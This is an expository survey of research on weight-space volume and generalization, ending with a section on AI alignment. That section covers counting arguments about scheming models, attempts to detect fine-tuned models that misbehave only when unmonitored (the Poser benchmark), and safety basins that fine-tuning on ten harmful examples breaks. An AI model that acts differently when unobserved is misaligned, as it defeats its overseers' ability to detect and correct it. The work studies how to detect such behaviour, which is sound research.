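A test on small networks could settle this. Scherlis and Belrose computed the full Hessian for their network with 4,810 weights, so comparing the spectra of a clean and a poisoned network of that size is feasible. The spectra alone would not settle it, because the region around that network is probably far from an ellipsoid. Scherlis and Belrose also suggest using Langevin sampling with thermodynamic integration as a ground truth for their estimator. Pakman and colleagues' random walk can handle networks with 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights, but it counts all networks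 with a given accuracy, not just those around a particular anchor.

Bae and Jeong ran the closest existing test with an independent sampler. They flipped up to half of the labels in a task of telling odd digits from even ones, using ten sets of images and training ten networks on each set at each noise level. As they flipped more labels, the share of good networks fell more sharply just outside the anchor, which agrees with the poisoned comparisons. Unlike Fan and colleagues, they included the wrong labels when measuring the loss, so networks trained with more flipped labels also had a harder condition to meet.

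## Does a larger measured region mean better generalization?

Most researchers who measure regions want to know which network will do better on new data. Even a perfect measurement of two regions would show only which one is larger, so they also need a reason to think that networks with larger regions generalize better.

### Describing a network in fewer bits

The oldest reason to expect a network in a larger region to generalize better comes from data compression. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in *Flat Minima* (1997) that such a network takes fewer bits to describe, because rounding its weights hardly changes the loss. A short description that fits the data is unlikely to fit by accident, so the network should also do well on new data.

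Scherlis and Belrose connect this to volume through the bits-back argument, which Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp introduced in 1993. Suppose someone wants to send a network's weights to a colleague. There are 1,024 possible settings, and 64 of them work equally well. Naming one setting takes 10 bits, but the sender can choose any of the 64, and this choice can carry 6 bits of another message. Sending the weights therefore takes a net 4 bits. If 128 settings worked equally well, it would take 3.

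For a region A in weight space and m training examples, the total description length in bits is

$$D_{KL}(U_A\,\|\,\mu_0)+\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim U_A}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log_2 p_\theta(x_i)\Big].$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the weights. $U_A$ is the uniform distribution over the region, and $\mu_0$ is the distribution of the weights at initialization. If $\mu_0$ is uniform over a box, this term is the base-2 logarithm of the box's volume divided by the region's volume, so doubling the region's volume reduces the term by one bit. If $\mu_0$ is Gaussian, the term also depends on the region's distance from the origin.

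The second term is the length of the description of the data for someone who already has the network. $p_\theta(x_i)$ is the probability that the network assigns to example i or, for a classifier, to its label. Confident correct predictions make this term small.

The balance between the terms depends on the amount of data. The labels of 60 handwritten digits contain at most 199 bits. In a network with 235,000 weights, making the region 1% wider in every direction saves about 3,400 bits, so with 60 examples the size of the region almost completely determines which description is shorter. The labels of 60,000 digits contain up to 199,000 bits, and a network that gets many of them wrong can need more extra bits to describe the labels than it saves on the weights.

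### A bound based on weight noise

PAC-Bayes bounds turn a similar idea into a guarantee. In a common version, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of m training examples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[R(\theta)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[\hat R(\theta)\big]+\sqrt{\frac{D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

- $R(\theta)$ is the network's error rate on new data, and $\hat R(\theta)$ is its error rate on the training data.
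- P, the prior, is a distribution over weights that the researcher fixes before seeing the data. A typical choice is a Gaussian centred on the initial weights.
- Q is a distribution that may depend on the data, such as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The bound covers the average network drawn from Q, not the trained network itself.
- $D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, in nats, measures how far training has moved the distribution. If both Gaussians have standard deviation σ in every direction, it equals the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ².
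- δ is the chance that the bound fails because the training examples were unrepresentative.

Suppose training moves the weights by a distance of 10, with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05. If the network still fits its training data when noise with σ = 0.05 is added to every weight, the square root is 0.41, so the average error rate on new data is at most 41%. At a flatter minimum, where the network still fits the data with σ = 0.1, this limit falls to 20%.

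This version of the bound depends on the average training error under weight noise, not on volume. Random directions estimate that average well, without raising any distance to the power n as a volume estimate does. Each noisy network's error rate is between 0 and 1, so 100 draws give the average to within about 5 percentage points, however many weights there are.

Volume does appear in the bound if Q is the prior restricted to a region A, because the KL divergence is then −ln P(A), where P(A) is the region's prior probability. Underestimating P(A) makes the bound looser but leaves it valid, so the lower bounds that Scherlis and Belrose calculate are suitable here. However, with 60,000 examples the square root is below 1 only if −ln P(A) is less than about 120,000 nats, or half a nat per weight for a network with 235,000 weights. At the 27 nats per weight estimated for Pythia 31M, 60,000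 examples would give no guarantee.

Under both arguments, a wide region can guarantee a low error rate, but a narrow one doesn't imply a high error rate, because another argument might give a better guarantee for the same network.

### One function with many curvatures

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017), Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed that a narrow region proves little about generalization. Their construction rescales the layers of a two-layer ReLU network, which changes the curvature of the loss but leaves every output unchanged.

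Suppose a network has one weight per layer and outputs $w_2\max(w_1x,0)$. If its only training example has input 1 and target 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$, the largest curvature at a minimum is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. Rescaling the weights $(w_1,w_2)$ from $(1,1)$ to $(10,0.1)$ raises this curvature from 2 to about 100 without changing the network's output for any input. In larger networks, the same kind of rescaling can turn a flat minimum that generalizes well into a sharp one that generalizes equally well.

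The usual reply is that training rarely produces such lopsided networks. Scherlis and Belrose accept the counterexample but consider the link between flatness and generalization fairly robust in practice. Experiments in *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima* (2020) support their view. In shallow and deep networks, local entropy, which measures how many good networks lie nearby, predicted generalization well.

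Another reply is to use a measure that rescaling can't change. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested versions of adaptive sharpness, which scales each weight's perturbation to the size of that weight. They used networks including image classifiers trained from scratch and large pretrained models after fine-tuning. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalization. It correlated mostly with training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or hurt generalization depending on the task. In several cases, sharper networks did better on data from a different distribution than the training data. So flatness can be a poor guide to generalization even when the measure accounts for rescaling.

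Later results are also mixed. Among the eight fine-tuned language models in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, flatter ones tended to follow instructions better. Fan and colleagues trained 50 networks on the same data from different random weights and found a noisy relation between volume and test accuracy. Its strength depended on the task and the number of examples.

### More data, smaller regions

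Experiments that vary the amount of training data provide the clearest evidence against the simple claim that larger regions generalize better. Fan and colleagues trained networks on 60 to 60,000 MNIST images, then measured every region using the loss on the same 60 images. The networks trained on only 60 images had the largest regions but labelled just 67.5% of the test images correctly. Those trained on all 60,000 had much smaller regions and reached 97.7%. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, where test accuracy was 19.7% with the smallest training set and 52.8% with the largest.

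Rare directions don't explain this result, since the average and shortest first-exit distances rank the networks in the same order. Even a perfect volume estimator would probably rank many of these networks differently from their test accuracy.

In Fan and colleagues' explanation, gradient descent tends to find the largest regions that fit the training data. Most small regions generalize badly, but a few generalize extremely well, and training on little data has almost no chance of finding those few. Adding data changes the loss, so regions that were large shrink or disappear, and one that was relatively small becomes the largest left.

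They also measured each network on its own training set. For image classifiers trained on D examples, the longest first-exit distance was roughly proportional to $D^{\alpha}$, with α = −0.18 for their main MNIST network. A thousand times more data made the distance about 3.5 times shorter. Convolutional networks did better with 60 images (70.5%) and had a weaker trend, with α = −0.09. Fan and colleagues suggest that when an architecture suits the task, the loss on a few examples already resembles the loss on many, so extra data changes the region less. But removing filter normalization weakened the main network's trend just as much, so the exponents depend as much on the measurement method as on the architecture.

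These findings are compatible with description length and PAC-Bayes. Someone who has only 60 labels has no reason to prefer the network trained on 60,000, since it fits those labels no better and takes more bits to describe. It generalizes better because it also learned from 59,940 other images, which can't be detected from the loss on the 60. Region size is a more sensible guide to generalization when comparing networks trained on the same data.

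### Grokking and sharpness-aware training

Even when two networks train on the same data, the one with the larger region can generalize worse if the other trains for longer. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but learns to generalize only much later. Fan and colleagues studied this in small networks trained on about a third of all the problems in arithmetic modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose sharply, while the region shrank a great deal. The region shrank steadily, even during the long period when test accuracy was flat.

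The steady decline in the measured region fits earlier research, in which networks gradually build a mechanism for modular arithmetic and then discard what they had memorized, better than it fits a random walk among many small regions and a few large ones. A random walk would probably enter a small region first and settle in a large one later. The mechanism is simple because it uses the cyclic structure of the problem, but it seems to need precise weights. Fan and colleagues point to experiments where other compression methods show the network becoming simpler during grokking, so a wide region is only one way for a network to have a short description.

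MNIST networks didn't behave like this. Training them for many more passes changed their volume and accuracy very little.

Fan and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves. SAM found larger regions than ordinary training with AdamW, and test accuracy was modestly higher. For their main MNIST network, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 67.8% with 60 images and from 97.7% to 97.8% with 60,000. The largest gains were on the Swiss roll with little data.

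Yet switching from AdamW to plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) improved MNIST accuracy slightly more than SAM did, and it generally produced smaller regions. The accuracies were 68.1% and 97.9%. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that SAM works by enlarging the region.

Across all these experiments, the relation between size and accuracy depends on what the researchers changed:

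| Change in training | Measured region | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More correctly labelled data | Smaller | Much higher |
| Extra mislabelled data | Smaller | Lower |
| Longer training on modular arithmetic | Smaller | Much higher |
| SGD in place of AdamW on MNIST | Smaller | Slightly higher |
| Smaller batches on MNIST | Larger | Higher |
| SAM | Larger | Slightly higher |

Knowing that one network's region is smaller than another's is not enough to tell whether it was trained on better or worse data. Fan and colleagues conclude that volume alone "cannot reliably predict generalization performance".

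### One region or all of them

The volume hypothesis could still be true. It is a claim about what training finds, and it depends on how the total volume of all networks that generalize well compares with the total volume of those that fit the data equally well but generalize badly. The volume of one region is only part of either total.

Suppose the networks that fit the data occupy one region of volume 100, where they generalize badly, and 1,000 separate regions of volume 1 each, where they generalize well. A probe would measure a much larger region around a bad network than around a good one, but a network drawn at random from the total volume would generalize well 91% of the time.

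Fan and colleagues use this argument to explain their exceptions. On the Swiss roll and in modular arithmetic, with enough data, training found regions smaller than those of networks trained on even more data. If there are very many such small regions, training could still be favoring larger total volume. Fan and colleagues didn't count the regions, so this remains a conjecture. Yang, Zhang and Shang give it some support in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025). They estimated total volumes in networks that show grokking and found a pronounced advantage for high-volume states, even though the region around a single network shrinks as it learns to generalize.

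The hypothesis is that most networks that fit the data, measured by volume, generalize well, and that training selects networks roughly in proportion to volume. In the strongest version that Scherlis and Belrose describe, the probability of ending at a weight vector θ is proportional to $\rho(\theta)e^{-L(\theta)}$, where ρ is the density at initialization and L is the loss. They think this is probably false for real networks, because ordinary training doesn't sample fairly within a region. They find it more plausible that training is fair between regions, so that the probability of ending in a region is proportional to its volume.

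A random-direction probe can't test the first part because it measures only the surroundings of one anchor. The tests below sample from the whole of weight space, or estimate how much of it each kind of network fills, without using rays.

### Guessing weights at random

The simplest test is guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a network fits every training example and therefore selects networks in proportion to volume. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) compared it with SGD on small training sets and found similar test accuracy. They got comparable results from another gradient-free method, and concluded that gradient descent isn't needed to explain generalization.

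*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found a problem with that comparison. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large give extreme outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network labels every training example correctly. The gradients then become tiny and SGD practically stops, even if some examples are still close to the decision boundary.

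Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks of a small image-classifying design called LeNet and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| SGD from weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD from standard initial weights | 96.3% |

The scale of the initial weights makes no difference to guess-and-check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change any label these networks predict. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fit the training data perfectly, but SGD improved almost all of them on the test images. Peleg and Hein conclude that networks as good as those SGD finds fill only a small part of the volume that fits the training data.

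In Peleg and Hein's experiments, wider networks did better with SGD, but the accuracy of guess-and-check stayed about the same, as did the chance that a random network fits the data. Deeper networks did worse with guess-and-check and no better with SGD. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helps guess-and-check, but they compared networks with equal normalized loss. Peleg and Hein showed that a different normalization reverses this trend, so they used plain test accuracy.

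Guess-and-check works only with very little data. Random guessing labels all of 32 images correctly about once in four billion tries when there are two classes. For 600 images and ten classes, it succeeds about once in 10⁶⁰⁰ tries. Peleg and Hein could therefore use at most 32 training images, from two classes.

### Probabilities of whole functions

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues avoided random guessing by calculating how likely a random network is to compute a particular function. They treated two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to every image in a test set. For each task, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated how often each function would appear among random networks that fit the same training data.

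Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process for the second estimate, a statistical model that exactly matches random networks when their layers are infinitely wide. The two sets of probabilities agreed well for several architectures, datasets and training algorithms. The probabilities of different functions varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most probable functions were simple and had low test error. The researchers infer that the architecture is the main reason networks generalize, and that the training algorithm makes a smaller difference.

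This is the most direct test of whether training follows volume, because it compares the two probabilities function by function. However, Peleg and Hein object that the infinite-width approximation doesn't apply to practical networks. Stopping training early may also have made SGD look more like random sampling. Mingard and colleagues usually stopped as soon as a network labelled every training example correctly, and later training can move the decision boundary further from the examples.

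### Entropy estimates

Physicists have tried to measure the total volumes directly, and they call the logarithm of a volume its entropy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) estimated entropies for a small network that separates points on a spiral. Most of the volume with very low training loss also had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with depth.

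In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to four tasks. They used molecular dynamics, in which the weights move like particles under simulated forces, to estimate how volume is distributed over training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the networks that make up most of the volume generally had better test performance than those SGD found. According to the version published in 2026, this advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

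High-volume networks may also be more robust. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes networks that were trained on modular arithmetic and then had to memorize noisy data. Networks sampled from high-entropy states kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW fell to about 75%. Both had generalized well before the noisy data was introduced, so test accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

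These results seem to contradict those of Peleg and Hein, who found that networks trained with SGD were clearly better than a typical network. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the two groups had used very different amounts of data and set out to measure what happens with amounts in between.

### Counting binary networks

Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1, so volume is simply the number of settings. They wanted to know how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. With about 76,000 weights, trying them all is impossible, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm:

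1. Start a random walk at some setting, with a provisional count of 1 for every combination of accuracies.
2. Propose flipping a few weights. Accept with a probability equal to the count for the current combination divided by the count for the new one, or always if this ratio is above 1. The walk therefore favours combinations that seem rare.
3. Multiply the count for the combination where the walk now is by a factor, which starts at about 2.7. This discourages the walk from returning there.
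4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace the factor by its square root and continue. Stop when it is almost exactly 1.

The walk can visit rare and common combinations equally often only if the provisional counts are proportional to the true ones. The algorithm therefore measures ratios of many orders of magnitude without relying on luck to find rare networks. But the slowest run took 645 hours, with every proposed network labelling all the training images and 10,000 test images.

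Pakman and colleagues ran it for three architectures with 30, 300 and 600 training images. The table shows the results for the smallest architecture, where "typical network" means the most common test accuracy among settings that fit all the training images. The ratio in the last column is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Dataset | Training images | Typical network | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
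|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The gap between gradient descent and a typical network generally shrinks as the training set grows. It fell in every case when the training set grew from 30 to 300 images. From 300 to 600 images, it rose slightly in one of six cases for full-batch gradient descent and in three of six for SGD, though by less than the variation between training runs. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training algorithm matters most when data are scarce and that volume explains more as data increase, which would reconcile the earlier results.

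The shrinking accuracy gap is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the gap has to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, even if one still makes far fewer mistakes. On MNIST, a typical network made 1.7 times as many errors as one trained by gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's advantage grew by this measure. It also grew for the two larger architectures on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, the advantage shrank by both measures in all three architectures.

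Gradient training was still better by 5 to 14 percentage points with 600 images. Nobody knows whether the gap would close with all 60,000 MNIST images. Pakman and colleagues also caution that ordinary networks, which have continuous weights, may behave differently.

### When a random network should generalize

Theory gives a reason why guess-and-check could work at all. Pakman and colleagues summarize an argument that needs only the share p of weight space that computes the correct function. A correct network always fits the data, so guess-and-check stops after at most about 1/p guesses on average. A network that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits m random training examples with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, or roughly $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The expected number of such networks among 1/p guesses that fit the data is therefore at most about $e^{-\varepsilon m}/p$, which is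 small once

$$m>\frac{\ln(1/p)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If one network in 10¹⁰⁰ is correct, slightly more than 4,600 examples are enough to make an error rate above 5% unlikely. The numerator is again a description length, but for the set of all networks that compute the function rather than for the region around one of them.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, show that p can be surprisingly large when a small network could do the job. Suppose 10 units per layer are enough, but the network has 512. The 10 useful units must have the right incoming weights from one another and weights near zero from the other 502. That fixes 5,120 of the 262,144 weights between two layers, or 2%, and the rest can take almost any value. For a network of width W and depth D that contains a sufficient one of width w and depth d, the error rate of a random network that fits m examples is at most about

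$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{m},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and constants. The bound grows in proportion to W, whereas the number of weights grows with its square. Madhow and Wang proved this for ReLU networks with continuous weights. They also cover training sets with some wrong labels, although the guarantee becomes weaker as the number of wrong labels grows.

But volume doesn't favour good solutions in every architecture. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied networks that reconstruct a simple (low-rank) matrix from a few measurements by multiplying several weight matrices together. They proved that as the layers get wider, guess-and-check gets worse, until it is no better than drawing random weights and ignoring the data. In the linear case, this happens because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices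 behave like independent random numbers, so fitting some of them gives no information about the others. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent can solve such problems, so good generalization here depends on the training algorithm.

Depth has the opposite effect in linear networks with suitably normalized weights. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess-and-check improves as these networks get deeper, until it generalizes perfectly. Multiplying many random matrices gives a product with one dominant pattern, which is the simplest structure a matrix can have. Peleg and Hein found that depth made guess-and-check worse in image classifiers, so the result for linear networks doesn't carry over to every network.

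## Can these estimates support arguments about AI alignment?

Some researchers hope that studying the regions around trained networks can help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. They have used these regions to argue about what training is likely to produce, to look for models that hide bad behaviour, and to judge whether a safe model will stay safe after further training. Each of these arguments has several premises, and a random-direction probe provides evidence about only one of them.

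### What training is likely to produce

The optimistic version of this argument is:

1. Training produces a type of network with a probability roughly proportional to the volume that type fills.
2. Honest networks fill more volume than deceptive ones that do equally well in training. (Probes would support this premise.)
3. So training is more likely to produce an honest network.

If deceptive networks filled more volume, the same reasoning would predict deception. Premise 1 comes from the volume hypothesis, which has had mixed results in tests on small networks.

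The best-known argument of this kind relies on counting goals instead of measuring volumes. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith discusses schemers, models that behave well in training only so they can gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. Carlsmith notes that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It has to value gold coins, something closely tied to them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, as long as behaving well now helps it get them later. Many more goals are therefore compatible with scheming, so we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

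Carlsmith doubts this strict version because it treats every goal as equally likely to come out of training. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of goals still possible. Then 100 extra steps would offset that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good explanation of why training would avoid it.

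Nora Belrose, who co-developed the local volume method, and Quintin Pope rejected both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They showed that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about networks trained on addition. There are 100 million addition problems with two four-digit numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so there are about 10 to the power 430 million possible functions. Almost all the functions that fit a training set of 992 problems fail on the rest, yet trained networks generalize. Counting functions would also imply that wider networks generalize worse, but in practice they usually generalize better. Belrose and Pope conclude that a large number of possible outcomes of one kind is no reason to expect that kind, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

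Critics answered that the relevant count is of weight settings, not functions. Many settings compute the same function, and simple functions have far more settings than complicated ones. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks generalize, so the wrong prediction from counting functions doesn't discredit every counting argument. One commenter on the essay added that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so training data can't rule out its goal the way more examples rule out bad arithmetic.

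Another commenter pointed to a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin was always there in training. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to fix this, even though astronomically many stranger rules also fitted the data. This is good evidence that training doesn't pick rules at random, but weaker evidence about schemers, because the agent was far too simple to scheme.

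A defender of the hazy argument can also accept the parody. It was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had trained large networks, and experiments later showed that it was less of a problem than the count suggested. We would need similar evidence about goals before dismissing scheming.

The post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle depends on how we pick the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick the midpoint along a random radius, and 1/4 if we pick the midpoint from the whole disc. A share of "possible goals" is also undefined until we know how training selects them. One reader objected that friendly goals would have a tiny share under almost any reasonable method. The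 author replied that this is another counting argument, now about methods of counting.

Volume in weight space would at least be a well-defined measure, because training starts from a known distribution of weights. But the volume around one network, the total volume of all networks with the same trait, and the chance that training reaches them are different quantities. In this invented example, each favours a different answer from the one before:

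| | Honest networks | Deceptive networks |
|---|---|---|
| Volume around one network | 1,000 | 1 |
| Number of separate regions | 10 | 90,000 |
| Total volume | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Chance that training ends there | 80% | 20% |

A probe measures only the first row of the table, while the last row depends on how training works. Training could overcome a volume difference of 10,000 orders of magnitude in about 33,000 steps at one halving per step, the rate in Carlsmith's example.

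A successfully deceptive model gives the same answers in training as an honest one, so neither the training loss nor the divergence on training inputs can distinguish them. The region around an honest network may therefore contain deceptive networks, and its volume can't be attributed to either trait. To measure the two volumes separately, researchers need inputs on which honest and deceptive models behave differently, and they have such inputs only for models they made deceptive on purpose.

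### Detecting a misaligned model

A probe could also serve as a warning test for a single model:

1. Hidden strategic reasoning makes a model's behaviour more sensitive to changes in its weights, so misaligned models have smaller local volumes.
2. This model has an unusually small local volume. (Probes would support this premise.)
3. So this model is more likely to be misaligned.

EleutherAI tested the idea in 2025 on models from the benchmark in *Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024). The benchmark has 36 copies of LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-weight language model, fine-tuned (trained further on a small dataset) to choose actions in role-play scenarios. Half always choose the harmless action, and the rest misbehave when they are unlikely to be caught. For example, one model chooses to sell data from smart-home devices only if the company doesn't monitor data access.

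Clymer and colleagues tested whether random noise can reveal which of two models is misaligned, using only prompts that both answer identically. They added a random vector to the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) at layer 15 and increased its size. The misaligned models began to choose harmful actions, while the aligned ones changed little. Across all 324 pairings of an aligned and a misaligned model, this method identified the misaligned one 98% of the time, compared with 64% for a baseline that used only the models' confidence.

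Since activation noise worked, weight noise seemed promising. EleutherAI estimated each model's local volume from 25 random directions, with a threshold such as 0.01 nats. The misaligned models were slightly less sensitive to weight noise on average than the aligned ones, the opposite of premise 1, but the difference was too small to classify models well. EleutherAI then restricted the weight noise to layer 15 and measured the effect of both kinds of noise by divergence, but the two methods still gave very different results.

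Even the 98% doesn't mean activation noise can detect misalignment in practice. The models learned their bad behaviour from about 1,200 examples each, and every one came with an aligned model for comparison. A developer worried about a single model has no aligned version to compare it with.

### Detecting unusual inputs

EleutherAI also tried to detect anomalous inputs, where a model reaches its answer in an unusual way. They computed a local volume for each input and turned it into a suspicion score.

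They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose two anomalous inputs score 5 and 2, and three normal inputs score 1, 3 and 4. The anomalous input has the higher score in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that normal inputs tend to get higher suspicion scores than anomalous ones.

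| Suspicion score | Average AUROC | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Small local volume | 0.380 | 8 |
| Unusual pattern of distances | 0.572 | 10 |
| Best method based on activations | 0.762 | 10 |

The first score treated a small volume as suspicious, but anomalous inputs tended to have larger volumes. Reversing the score would give 0.620, still well below 0.762, and a user would have to know in advance to reverse it. For the second score, EleutherAI used the same random directions for every input and recorded how far the weights had to move along each one. It treated an input as suspicious if its list of distances was unlike those of trusted inputs. This second score was only slightly better than chance.

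### Volume and simplicity

EleutherAI also found no evidence that local volume reveals which functions a network design favours. According to earlier research, common designs favour simple functions even before training, and larger weights or more layers make those functions more complex. If volume measures simplicity, these changes should reduce the volume.

EleutherAI varied the number of extra layers from one to five, the scale of the weights by a factor of ten, and the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output). They measured 100 random networks for each setting. Contrary to expectation, volume did not fall with larger weights or more layers. They then trained networks on modular addition. Networks with the activation functions ReLU and GELU had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks grokked.

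These results don't prove that volume is unrelated to simplicity. The earlier research measured the complexity of a network's outputs by their frequencies and by how well they compress, and these properties may differ from volume. Adding layers also changes the number of weights, and a probe's error can grow with that number.

### Was the estimator at fault?

A probe with 25 random directions can miss nearly all of a region's volume, so these tests can't show whether the true volumes around aligned and misaligned models differ. But EleutherAI expected a difference because they thought a strategizing model would change more under small weight perturbations. That prediction is about typical directions, and 25 are usually enough to test it. The prediction failed, at least for the small divergences they used, and a better volume estimator would not change that result.

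The second anomaly score uses the distances directly, without raising them to the power n, so missing volume can't explain its poor result. More likely, an input's sensitivity to random weight changes is a weak indicator of whether the input is anomalous.

The size of the perturbation could still matter. In EleutherAI's replication, activation noise separated the models only at strengths of 14 or more, out of a maximum of 20, whereas the weight noise was tested only up to a small divergence. The misaligned models might become more sensitive only under much larger weight changes. Repeating the weight test at the divergences where activation noise separated the models would be an easy check.

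Testing volume itself would require networks small enough for a sampler that moves inside the region, some trained with a hidden bad behaviour and some without. EleutherAI concluded that individual weights are too hard to interpret, and instead moved on to studying how a model's behaviour depends on its training data.

### Safety basins

Random directions also appear in arguments about whether a safe model will remain safe:

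1. The model stays safe when its weights move a certain distance in random directions. (Probes would support this premise.)
2. Fine-tuning moves the weights no further than that.
3. So the model stays safe after fine-tuning.

This conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true, because fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in random directions.

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng, Chen and colleagues found evidence for premise 1 in four open language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They moved the weights along random directions, scaled to the size of each layer, and gave the altered models 80 harmful requests. The models kept refusing up to a certain distance, beyond which their safety dropped abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the region within that distance a safety basin.

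They summarize it in a score called VISAGE, the average safety margin of the altered models along three random directions. If altered models comply with 15% of harmful requests on average, the score is 85. The score is not a volume, although its full name includes the word "volumetric". It leaves out altered models that comply with every request, so a narrow basin can score as high as a wide one. It also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. Deleting these instructions lowered one Mistral model's score from 74 to 21 without changing its weights.

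Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on harmful examples. LLaMA2, which had a VISAGE score of 85, complied with 0.2% of 520 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 85% after training on just ten harmful examples. Vicuna, which had a score of 73, went from 2.5% to 89%. The model with the higher score remained slightly safer, but with only two models, this would happen half the time by chance. In both cases, the basin gave almost no protection. Adding 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones kept both models safe, so the choice of data mattered much more than the score.

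*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) makes the stronger claim that models with higher VISAGE scores need more harmful data before their alignment breaks. It computes the score from 100 random directions. Using more directions makes the average more stable, but nearly all random directions are almost perpendicular to the path that fine-tuning takes. Peng and colleagues knew this, and plotted their fine-tuning runs along the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one instead.

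*AsFT* (2025) defines a safety basin as a set of points in a plane spanned by two random directions. In a model with 7 billion weights, a fine-tuning update's projection onto such a plane is typically only about 0.002% as long as the update itself. The update can therefore leave the safe region while hardly moving within the plane.

### Random and chosen directions in a quadratic bowl

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss of safety by the KL divergence from the original model's outputs. For a small change in the weights Δ, this is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, the Hessian of the divergence at the original model. A step of length η in a random direction therefore increases the divergence by an average of about η²/2 times the mean curvature, while a step of the same length along the steepest axis increases it by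 about η²/2 times the largest curvature.

Suppose a model has a billion weights, with a curvature of 100 along ten axes and zero along all the others. These are the results for a step of length 1:

| Direction | Share of squared length along the steep axes | Loss of safety in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000001% | 0.0000005 |
| A fine-tuning update | 1% | 0.5 |
| Along one steep axis | 100% | 50 |

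With a threshold of 0.01 nats, a walk in a typical random direction leaves the safe region at a distance of about 141, while a walk along a steep axis leaves it at 0.014. The fine-tuning update in the table has 99% of its squared length in harmless directions, but it still raises the loss by fifty times the threshold. A share of just 0.02% in steep directions would reach the threshold. The chance that a random direction has at least that share is less than one in 10 to the power 43,000, so no practical number of random tests would be likely to find the danger.

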